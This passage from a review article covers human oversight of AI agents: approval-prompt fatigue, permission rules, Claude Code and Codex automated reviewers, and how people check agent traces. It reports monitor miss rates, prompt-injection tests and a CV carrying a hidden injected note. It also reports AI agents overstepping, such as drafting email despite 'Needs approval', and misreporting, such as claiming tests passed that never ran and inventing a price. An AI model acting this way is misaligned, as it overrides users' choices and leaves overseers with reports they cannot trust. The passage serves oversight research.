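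The ledger did not help in the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the ledger. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain. Participants also saw only correct statements, but in a separate test the monitoring software missed 13 of 120 violations. Users who have learned to rely on the sentence above the buttons might be less likely to notice when it leaves something out.

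With the ledger, people took about twice as long to decide as with the short description and rated the work as considerably more demanding. They also refused more legitimate requests, 14.2% against 8.3%. Someone using the ledger to answer 100 legitimate requests a day would wrongly refuse about 14 of them. Users of a real product probably wouldn't put up with that, and Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of their prompts.

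### Why catch rates differ so much between studies

People with the plainest interface in this study stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Other experiments widen the range of results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that people who had to approve or deny every action in a simulated day blocked 59.6% of the overreach, though approval rates for overreaching actions ranged from 21% to 88% depending on the action.

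In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do ordinary jobs using an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one job, a hidden note in a CV made the agent favour that candidate. The researchers did not mention attacks and asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 8.6% of the people who had seen a general warning at the start said yes or were unsure. The figure was 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people but reports these rates for groups of 183, 60 and 60, so the ranking of the warnings is less certain than the finding that all three rates were low.

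| Study | What the person was there to do | How common the bad cases were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Finish a job with an agent's help | Every job | 8.6–25% noticed something |
| Anthropic | Finish coding tasks | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | Allow or refuse each action | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Allow or refuse each request | Half of the requests | 45.0–75.8% |

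The measures are not equivalent, because noticing something odd is different from refusing it, and a person may reasonably welcome an action they didn't ask for, such as a call to confirm a flight. Still, the two low results come from people who were trying to finish something else, and the two high ones from people whose whole task was to judge. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants who knew what to look for and had to sort phishing emails from genuine ones got about three in four right. Real users of an agent are much closer to Li and colleagues' participants, because they want the tickets or the report and the prompt interrupts them.

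Rarity can't explain Li and colleagues' result, because every job contained an attack. It may explain much of the gap between the other studies.

### Why people miss what they seldom see

Psychologists have studied how well people spot rare targets for two decades, mostly with baggage scans, medical images and letters on a screen. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage experiment in which people missed four times as large a share of targets when targets appeared in 1% of bags instead of 50%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes the same weakness in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

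One explanation is that people become slower to say yes to "is this a target?". Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, separates how well a person can tell bad cases from harmless ones from how much suspicion they need before they act on it. The first quantity is

d′ = z(share of bad cases caught) − z(share of harmless cases wrongly flagged)

where *z* converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Small studies found larger shifts than big ones, so the true average may be smaller than the published one. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

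Hossain and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how this could affect approvals. With the short description, people refused 45.0% of unsafe requests and 8.3% of legitimate ones. That gives a d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, of about 1.26. With the ledger, d′ was about 1.77, so the extra information made people better at telling the requests apart as well as readier to refuse. If malicious requests became rare, people might grow more reluctant to refuse. If they refused only 3% of legitimate requests and d′ stayed the same, they would catch about 27% of unsafe requests with the short description and 46% with the ledger, instead of 45% and 76%. The ledger would still help, but even with it, more than half of the unsafe requests would get through.

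That calculation treats a group of people as one person and assumes that reading a prompt is like searching a suitcase for a weapon. None of the four approval studies varied only how rare the bad actions were, and Hossain and colleagues list such a test as future work. The visual search evidence also comes mostly from tasks where targets appeared in 2–5% of cases, and a well-behaved agent may propose dangerous actions far less often.

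A different explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, these reports explained misses so well that the rarity of the targets added almost nothing to the explanation. Still, given earlier research, Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably also has some effect of its own.

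The two explanations imply different remedies. Fewer prompts and shorter sessions should help if people's minds wander, and the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits this explanation. But if people have come to expect every prompt to be harmless, even a rested user will approve a dangerous action, as most of Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions. Changing that expectation requires showing people some prompts for dangerous actions.

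### Can designers keep people alert?

Adding more people is a tempting answer, but it depends on how they vote. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed students' judgements of blood cells when only 10% were cancerous. The students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and a majority vote of seven did worse than one student. If each person catches a share *p* of the bad cases, a majority of three catches

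p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is less than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. At the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers, a majority of three would catch about 5%. If any one of the three could stop the command, they would catch a little over a third, provided that their mistakes were unrelated. They would also stop nearly three times as many harmless commands, and people who expect harmless prompts tend to miss the same things.

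Seeing an agent fail can make people briefly more careful. *Looks Fine to Me* found that users of coding agents caught hidden defects more often right after the agent had visibly failed, but this advantage faded once the agent produced a correct result in between. Users of an agent that rarely fails therefore get few such reminders.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known bad items among the real ones to see whether the reviewer catches them. It also suggests tracking how long people take to review. If review time drops while the approval rate stays the same, or if reviews take no longer when the agent's actions become more complicated, the person may have stopped reading.

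Planted items have had mixed results in visual search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies, including slower responses and working in pairs, but only one increased the detection of rare targets. That remedy, short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, also led to more false alarms. Epping and colleagues had similar success on a platform where people label medical images. They made half of the practice cases cancerous while keeping the real cases at 20%, and people missed fewer of the real cancers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, reports that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

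In both successful versions, a large share of the practice cases were bad. Showing users one fake dangerous prompt a month probably won't stop them from expecting harmless ones, and showing them ten a day would add to their fatigue. Separate training sessions would avoid the extra daily prompts, but most people who want an agent to book museum tickets are unlikely to sit through them. An employer could require the sessions for staff who approve payments or changes to live databases, where a missed action does enough harm to justify the time.

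## Should a person, a standing rule or a second model decide?

When an agent requests permission, the user can decide on the spot or set a standing rule in advance, or the software can pass the request to an automated reviewer. Current products combine these methods and differ mainly in which method handles which requests.

### From what the user wants to what the software blocks

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 research proposals and five commercial agents that let users set their own permissions. They divide the process into three stages: the user states a policy, the system translates it into a form it can apply, and a mechanism enforces it while the agent works.

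Suppose the user wants the agent to spend no more than €60 on museum tickets. They could write that as a sentence, choose "ask" for spending from a menu, or write a small program. The menu is quickest but has no place for the amount. The system then has to work out which actions count as spending, which is easy for a tool called "pay" and hard for a button marked "Continue". To enforce the limit, ordinary code can compare the price with 60 and will always give the same answer. An AI model can also judge whether a booking fee counts towards the limit, but it may decide differently next time. Alternatively, the system can leave the decision to the user.

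A policy can fail when a classifier misjudges which tools it covers. Yan built a classifier that predicts from a tool's name and description what kinds of action it takes, such as spending, sending or deleting. With a "never" rule on each kind of action, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered, and stopped 4% that it should have left alone. Yan deliberately included many ambiguous tools, so the error rate would be lower on an ordinary selection. Still, a user who chooses "never" probably doesn't expect any exceptions.

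Exact rules avoid this uncertainty but can miss a command that is worded slightly differently. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a rule that requires approval before "git push", a command that uploads code. The rule doesn't match the same command with an option inserted between "git" and "push".

Of the 21 proposals, 12 are designed to keep the user's effort low, 11 use a formal policy language that leaves less room for misreading, and 12 enforce policies without relying on an AI model's judgement. None fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which most of the commercial agents did better.

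### Why products prompt constantly or explain little

Michael and Roesner tried the five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended towards one of two extremes. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked for approval before every action that its permissions covered, and users could not approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let users switch an automated reviewer on or off, but only for all tools at once.

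The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With email drafting set to "Needs approval", it created a draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm, but users who chose "Needs approval" would expect to make the decision themselves, and apparently a model sometimes made it for them.

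The two extremes likely exist because neither constant prompts nor a general-purpose reviewer requires anyone to write a policy. Whoever writes an exact policy has to anticipate the actions of an agent that can use almost any program, and a company can't expect millions of customers to do that.

### What happened when people wrote their own rules

Yan tested whether a much simpler kind of rule would help. In an August 2026 study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting an inbox and getting to the airport. The user's requests called for 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

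One group allowed or refused each action. For the second group, a model triaged the actions, running eight automatically and sending ten to the person. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Person decides everything | Model triage | User's own rules |
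|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time on decisions and setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules did badly mainly because most of them left the decision to the user. Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreaching actions between them. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and people approved 133 of them. So people explicitly approved about nine in ten of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

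Reading private information was overreach both times it came up, so "never" would have blocked it without obstructing any of the day's tasks. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance which actions the tasks would require, and "never" rules for other kinds of action blocked 11 that were required. Before the day began, people had also said how they wanted the agent to handle examples of each kind of action. In 56 cases, someone was later prompted to approve an overreaching action to which they had answered "never", and 24 of these were approved. The details may have changed their minds, or they may have stopped thinking about it.

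The rule-writers approved much more than people who saw every action, which is harder to explain. Those most opposed to an action could have chosen "never", which would have kept them out of the approval figures, but the rule-writers' approval rate is still 58% if the 31 automatic blocks count as refusals. Perhaps they felt their rules had already screened the requests, though Yan did not ask them for reasons. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

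The triage group's result matters more for the design of automated reviewers. The model sent ten actions to the person, including all seven that overreached. If it had blocked those ten instead of asking, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three actions the user needed (throwing away an advertisement, booking a $35 ride and deleting a duplicate file). People approved 142 of the 308 overreaching actions it referred to them. Rarity can't explain these approvals, since seven of every ten prompts they saw were for overreaching actions.

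This small, single-author study used a scripted day that took about 11 minutes and put none of the participants' own money or messages at risk. After the first round of random assignment, Yan recruited more people for the rules group only, and these later recruits might have differed from the rest. However, among the first 94 participants, the rules group trailed the people who decided everything by 25 percentage points, compared with 20 in the full sample. The gap between the rules and triage groups is less certain because it was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

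The four categories were also so broad that someone happy for the agent to pay for a taxi but not a lounge pass could only choose "ask". Yan suggests that the software should look for patterns in people's answers and propose narrower rules for them to confirm. A user who always approves messages to a roommate, for example, could allow those and still have the agent ask about messages to anyone new.

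### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

Claude Code's auto mode uses an automated reviewer for most of the actions that would otherwise produce a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026 and Anthropic's earlier engineering account, an action goes through these steps:

1. The software checks the user's standing rules. A "never" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule produces a prompt and a narrow "allow" rule lets it run. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one covering every Python program, because they would hide the riskiest commands from the reviewer.
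2. Most actions that only read information, or that edit files in the project folder, run without review.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, which first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it looks again and reasons through the case before deciding.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of a way around the block.
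5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action.

The last step needs a user who is present. In the engineering account, the run ended at that point if no user was available. According to the November documentation, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and hostile text on a page can't reach it directly. A separate check scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to anything suspicious. However, without this context, the reviewer can't always determine where a detail came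 from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels one with a particular number, the reviewer has no way to check whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

Teams of agents need additional checks. When an orchestrator gives another agent a task, the instruction appears where a user's message normally would, so any task looks authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the task before the orchestrator delegates it, and then each of the other agent's actions. It also checks the completed work before the orchestrator reads the report. If it finds a problem in the completed work, the orchestrator still gets the report, but with a security warning at the top.

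By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as changing live systems, permanently destroying files that existed before the session, and merging code that no human has approved. The user can lift most of these blocks by naming the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. A few blocks are hard denials, which no request can lift. The built-in hard denial covers sending code or secrets to outsiders, and a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

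The reviewer also enforces limits that the user types into the conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the agent can't decide that the condition has been met. But the documentation warns that such a limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation, and it recommends a "never" rule for any limit that has to hold. The instruction Summer Yue gave her email agent disappeared this way.

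### How often the reviewer is wrong

When Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The quick first check alone would have blocked 8.5%, so the second check removes most false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than an employee wanted, the first check alone missed 6.6%, while both checks together missed 17%, or about nine cases.

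In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic's engineers tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix they found did more harm than good. They concede that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, tested the reviewer on artificial cases designed to expose its weaknesses. Anthropic reports that the share of these cases it missed fell from 12% to 7% after the reviewer was strengthened. Because the cases were harder than ordinary work, 7% isn't an estimate of how often it misses dangerous actions in everyday use.

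The payroll company Gusto found a block in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 1 − 0.996²⁶, or about 10%, chance of at least one false alarm.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

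These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often the system flagged each kind. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, there would be about 6.3 sessions with serious harm in every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 in every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking.

Users had also chosen their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at Gusto describes leaving auto mode to work on live infrastructure and checking each action by hand. If many others do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because they include the riskier work. The bias could also run the other way, because auto mode sessions may last longer and give the agent more chances to do harm. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't establish that.

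A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs allows a cleaner comparison, though only for prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded when the latest Claude models ran without the reviewer, so the models provided nearly all the protection. The test gives better evidence for an automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, where 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without a reviewer and 5.83% with one.

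### What current products do

Auto mode began as an optional preview for Team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual paid plans and the Team plan. In late October Anthropic began extending that default to most Claude apps. By late November it was the default on every plan for people using Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Sessions still start in manual mode for organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law.

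OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can edit certain files and run commands but can't use the network. The reviewer checks only the agent's requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative to four of those seven and asked the user about the other three, so the user got three prompts instead of the 720 that manual approval would have required.

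Automated review in Codex isn't a guarantee either. The reviewer caught 90.3% of a set of artificial overreach cases, and it can't catch harm that occurs entirely inside the sandbox. The two companies' designs differ in what they show the reviewer and what they do when it keeps refusing. The Codex details below come from OpenAI's *Auto-review*, as of spring 2026.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
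|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Most reading, and edits in the project folder | Anything the sandbox allows |
| Does the reviewer see what the agent has read? | No | Usually, where relevant |
| What happens after repeated blocks | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent stops after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| How the user can override a block | By naming the exact action, except for hard denials | By approving one retry, which the reviewer checks again |

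Showing the reviewer model what the agent has read helps it distinguish details the agent looked up from those it invented, but also exposes the reviewer to any hostile text in that material. No published experiment compares showing the material with withholding it while keeping everything else equal.

Both companies limit what the reviewer can decide when an agent operates ordinary programs and websites. Codex still asks the user directly for access to an app on the computer. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as it stood in August, automated review is the default in the newer version of the browser extension, but the agent needs the user's explicit permission to grant an authorisation or enter potentially sensitive information into a page. The agent may not make purchases or permanently delete anything, even with the user's permission. On the museum errand, the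 agent could compare tickets but would have to leave the payment to the user.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a service, announced on 13 November, that lets agents pay without seeing the card number and requires the user to pass a security check for every purchase. It starts with US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro who use dots, OpenAI's background agents. The check is a Face ID scan, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026). A scan makes it hard for anyone else to approve a purchase, but it can't show whether the user noticed a mistake, such as tickets for Saturday instead of Sunday.

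### Which decisions should stay with people?

The best reason to keep people in charge of high-stakes actions is that these actions are often legitimate only with their consent. Anthropic's reviewer most often fails by misjudging whether the user agreed, which the user can settle by answering a question. Prompting users only about high-stakes actions also keeps prompts rare enough to stand out. *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), an essay by the consultancy AI Guild Blue, proposes live approval only for actions that are both high-stakes and irreversible. Users would review reversible high-stakes actions later, in a batch, and rules would settle irreversible but trivial ones.

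Experienced users already set limits of this kind. Anthropic chose the customers that Vorwerck interviewed, so they are likely to be enthusiasts, yet engineers at each company described work they keep away from the reviewer. The Gusto engineer checks changes to live infrastructure, and one at the self-driving company Nuro reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they are posted. A manager at Garner Health has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

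However, a person asked to approve an action may not catch a mistake. Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a model had picked out for them. Requiring approval from both the reviewer and the user would be safer for high-stakes actions. The user would give consent, and the reviewer would catch much of what the user overlooked.

Claude Code does not appear to work that way. In its documented order of steps, an action that matches an "ask" rule goes straight to the user, and the reviewer doesn't check it. Some of these engineers switch to manual mode for sensitive work, which removes the reviewer completely. That may be worthwhile for someone who reads carefully. But the average tester in Anthropic's experiment caught far fewer dangerous commands than the reviewer did. For a user like that, manual mode could make a dangerous action more likely to go through,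 even though it looks like the more cautious setting.

The alternative is to use human judgement mainly for setting boundaries. Claude Code's users can describe in plain language which services they trust, which data is sensitive and what the agent must never do, and the reviewer checks every action it receives against those descriptions. The user can think the limits through before the work starts, and fatigue doesn't weaken their enforcement. Engineers at Nuro, for instance, have banned the most dangerous deletion commands outright.

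But Nuro's engineers know which commands are dangerous, while most of Yan's participants avoided committing themselves even on four simple categories. People who don't write their own boundaries get the company's. Anthropic's reviewer started with more than twenty built-in rules about what to block, and by late November its documentation listed more than forty. These rules are probably better than what most users would write, and they spare people a job few seem to want. But they mostly reflect Anthropic's judgement, and an agent can follow all of them and still do something a particular user would have refused.

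## Can people tell whether the finished result is right?

If nobody notices a mistake while the agents are working, the last chance to catch it is when the user looks at the result. The user's main help at that point is the trace.

In Magentic-UI, the trace starts with the request and the plan. Each step lists every action in a line of text, usually with the agent's reason and a link to a screenshot. Each step ends with a short summary, and a longer summary presents the final answer. Users can read the whole trace or collapse the steps and read only the summaries.

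### Too much detail or too little

Most of a full trace has no bearing on the answer. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, reviewed 96 web agent traces and marked the steps a person would need to see to verify the result. The agents took about 12 steps per task, but only about three were needed for verification. The rest were steps such as loading home pages, failed clicks and abandoned searches. The important steps don't stand out in the trace. In one, the agent searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, an error that takes up no more space than a scroll.

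Summaries are short enough to read but leave out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing messages with logs of their actions in 5,115 sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. On average, a message referred to about one action in eleven.

Unsupported claims in an agent's summary are worse than omissions, which no summary can avoid. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files but never run a test. Summaries also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it, so a user who reads only the summary may not learn of the departure.

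Sometimes no agent writes the final answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and four other agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter shut down the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then produced an answer.

The full trace is often worth reading despite its length. Wang and colleagues had an AI model examine 95 failed runs of several multi-agent systems, and in 72% of them it found that evidence against the error had appeared in the trace before the run ended. In most of these cases no agent had acted on the evidence, so a person reading the trace could have caught the error. In the other 28% of runs, even a perfect reader would have had to look outside the trace. These percentages are rough because they rest on one model's reading.

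### A price the agent made up

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people find errors in Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The first drew on the same sessions as the usability findings. The person and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, the recipe collection in 5 of 10 and the aquarium passes in 10 of 12.

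The aquarium question was how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes instead of day tickets for four visits. The agent needed a youth price for the five-year-old. After six failed attempts to find one, it estimated a price and used it in the calculation like a real one. If the estimate was $5 too low, the saving would be $20 too low, and nothing about the final figure would look odd. Three of the six people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

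The failed pizza order was simpler. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the log listed three items as added to the cart. The cart in the browser held only two, but the participant believed the log.

Four people focused on the final result instead of the trace, and another four investigated only if something in the output looked unlikely. People with either habit would miss an estimate that looked plausible.

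### Three ways to condense a trace

The second study tested whether a better summary would help. Participants came back to a finished task and judged whether the answer was right, using one of three views that the researchers had prepared by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation view explained the answer in a paragraph, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification view listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had apparently met. The full trace was available with all three views.

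| View | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

The specification looks best, but each view had its own three tasks, so the flowchart's errors may have been harder to spot. The two differ by only six judgements. People also spent over two minutes longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, so some of its advantage may come from the extra checking.

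### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the specification beside the full trace and linked the two, so that clicking a requirement brought up the supporting text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross meant something contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

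| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g expresses a difference in terms of how much individual results vary:

g = (mean with new interface − mean with ordinary trace) ÷ standard deviation × small-sample correction

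People who caught an error did so 41 seconds sooner with the new interface, which is by convention a medium effect (g = −0.65), given that individual times varied by about 62 seconds around the average. Across all judgements, the saving was about 12 seconds, a small effect (g = −0.29).

The accuracy figures amount to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new interface. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each, and that the improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers. With the new interface, people were more confident about the 11 errors they missed.

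With so few judgements, a tie doesn't prove that the interfaces are equally good. Even if every judgement were independent, the result would be compatible with people catching about 28 percentage points more errors with the new interface, or 28 fewer. The rise in false confidence comes from comparing 11 judgements with 11 others, and its interval ranges from almost no effect to a very large one. Twelve people are enough to discover that a review tool can mislead somebody and to hear from them how it happened, but far too few to measure how often it does.

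The ticks are a likely cause. The researchers filled in the list from the agent's own account, so any requirement the trace wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. One participant complained that the list had no degrees of confidence and seemed "100% confident".

HANSEL, the review tool that Zhang and colleagues built, produced a similar pattern. It opens the pages that mattered as live websites, with the agent's filters and searches still in place. Fourteen people judged 46 of 56 answers correctly with it and 42 of 56 with ordinary source links. Their correct judgments took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the links. Saving time has some value in itself, because people may skip checking if they find it tedious.

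### Why a sensible process persuades people

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

An outline of the process shows whether the agent chose a good method, but not whether it carried the method out properly. Finding the day prices, multiplying by four and subtracting the cost of the passes is the right way to answer the aquarium question, even if the agent invented one of the prices. If 95% of correct runs and 90% of incorrect ones have a sensible outline, someone who thought an answer had a 70% chance of being right should raise that to only 71% after seeing one. People seem to raise it much further. An AI model can explain a method clearly whether or not it has done the work, but people perhaps judge it as they would a colleague,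 who has usually done the work if they can explain the method clearly.

Experiments outside computer use support part of this account. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people AI answers to science and maths problems that were too hard for them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. The published results imply these acceptance rates:

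| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In these figures, nearly all the extra acceptance that came with reasoning was of right answers, although Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The reasoning did not help people reject wrong answers. People accepted wrong answers at a lower rate only when they saw arguments on both sides, and that six-point drop could be chance because each group had just 25 people.

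*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of false confidence. In the study, 86 programmers judged AI-written statements about what a piece of code should do. They correctly judged 74% of the correct statements and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Poor explanations made them less accurate than good explanations did, and more confident than they were with no explanation.

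Showing the process does help if the error is visible in it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 students to find errors planted in worked solutions to school maths problems. The students located the faulty step 66% of the time in plain text and 85% in a diagram that connected each number to the operation that produced it. A flowchart of an agent's actions did worst in the second Magentic-UI study, but a flowchart may not show the error. It may have a box for "find youth price" and no sign that the agent guessed, whereas the maths diagram displays the wrong number itself.

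### When the user's idea of "right" changes

Sometimes there is no fixed answer to check against. Day prices at the aquarium varied with the date, and of the three people in the first study who noticed, one wanted the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. None of them could have put their preference in the plan, because they didn't yet know that prices varied.

Other participants changed their minds once they saw what was available. Some added dishes from the menu, and some wanted the recipe file laid out differently. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that was "probably good enough". That was a sensible decision when choosing an appetiser, but it would be a poor one when checking a list of allergens.

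When the request leaves something open, the agent tends to take the easiest path. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed this with two Seattle attractions. The children's museum lists all its prices on one page, and the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington State. The aquarium requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency, and there the agent consistently assumed that they didn't. A reviewer who compares either answer only with the request will find no conflict, because the request didn't say where the family lived.

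### Tests that can't expose the error

People who check can still miss a defect if their check would give the same result with or without it. *Looks Fine to Me* measured how often this happens among 36 participants, who each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Two of each person's tasks had a hidden defect, but the agent's code still passed the compulsory checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed just 28 of 71 hidden defects.

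In one task, the code had to add up a gym member's charges, and it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Three possible tests show the difficulty:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| One approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| An approved charge of $40 and a cancelled one of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| An approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

Someone who ran the first two tests would have done some real work and learned nothing about the defect.

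Participants did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 cases included a check that was aimed at the task's requirements and produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Participants fixed the defect in 26 of those 35 cases and in two of the other 36. In five cases, they had the revealing evidence in front of them but didn't recognise what it meant.

People were usually confident even when they missed a defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such cases. Time was a better sign than confidence, since they spent about 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and about six on those where they missed it. The overall success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only 1 of 12 fixed an error that merged back-to-back gym classes.

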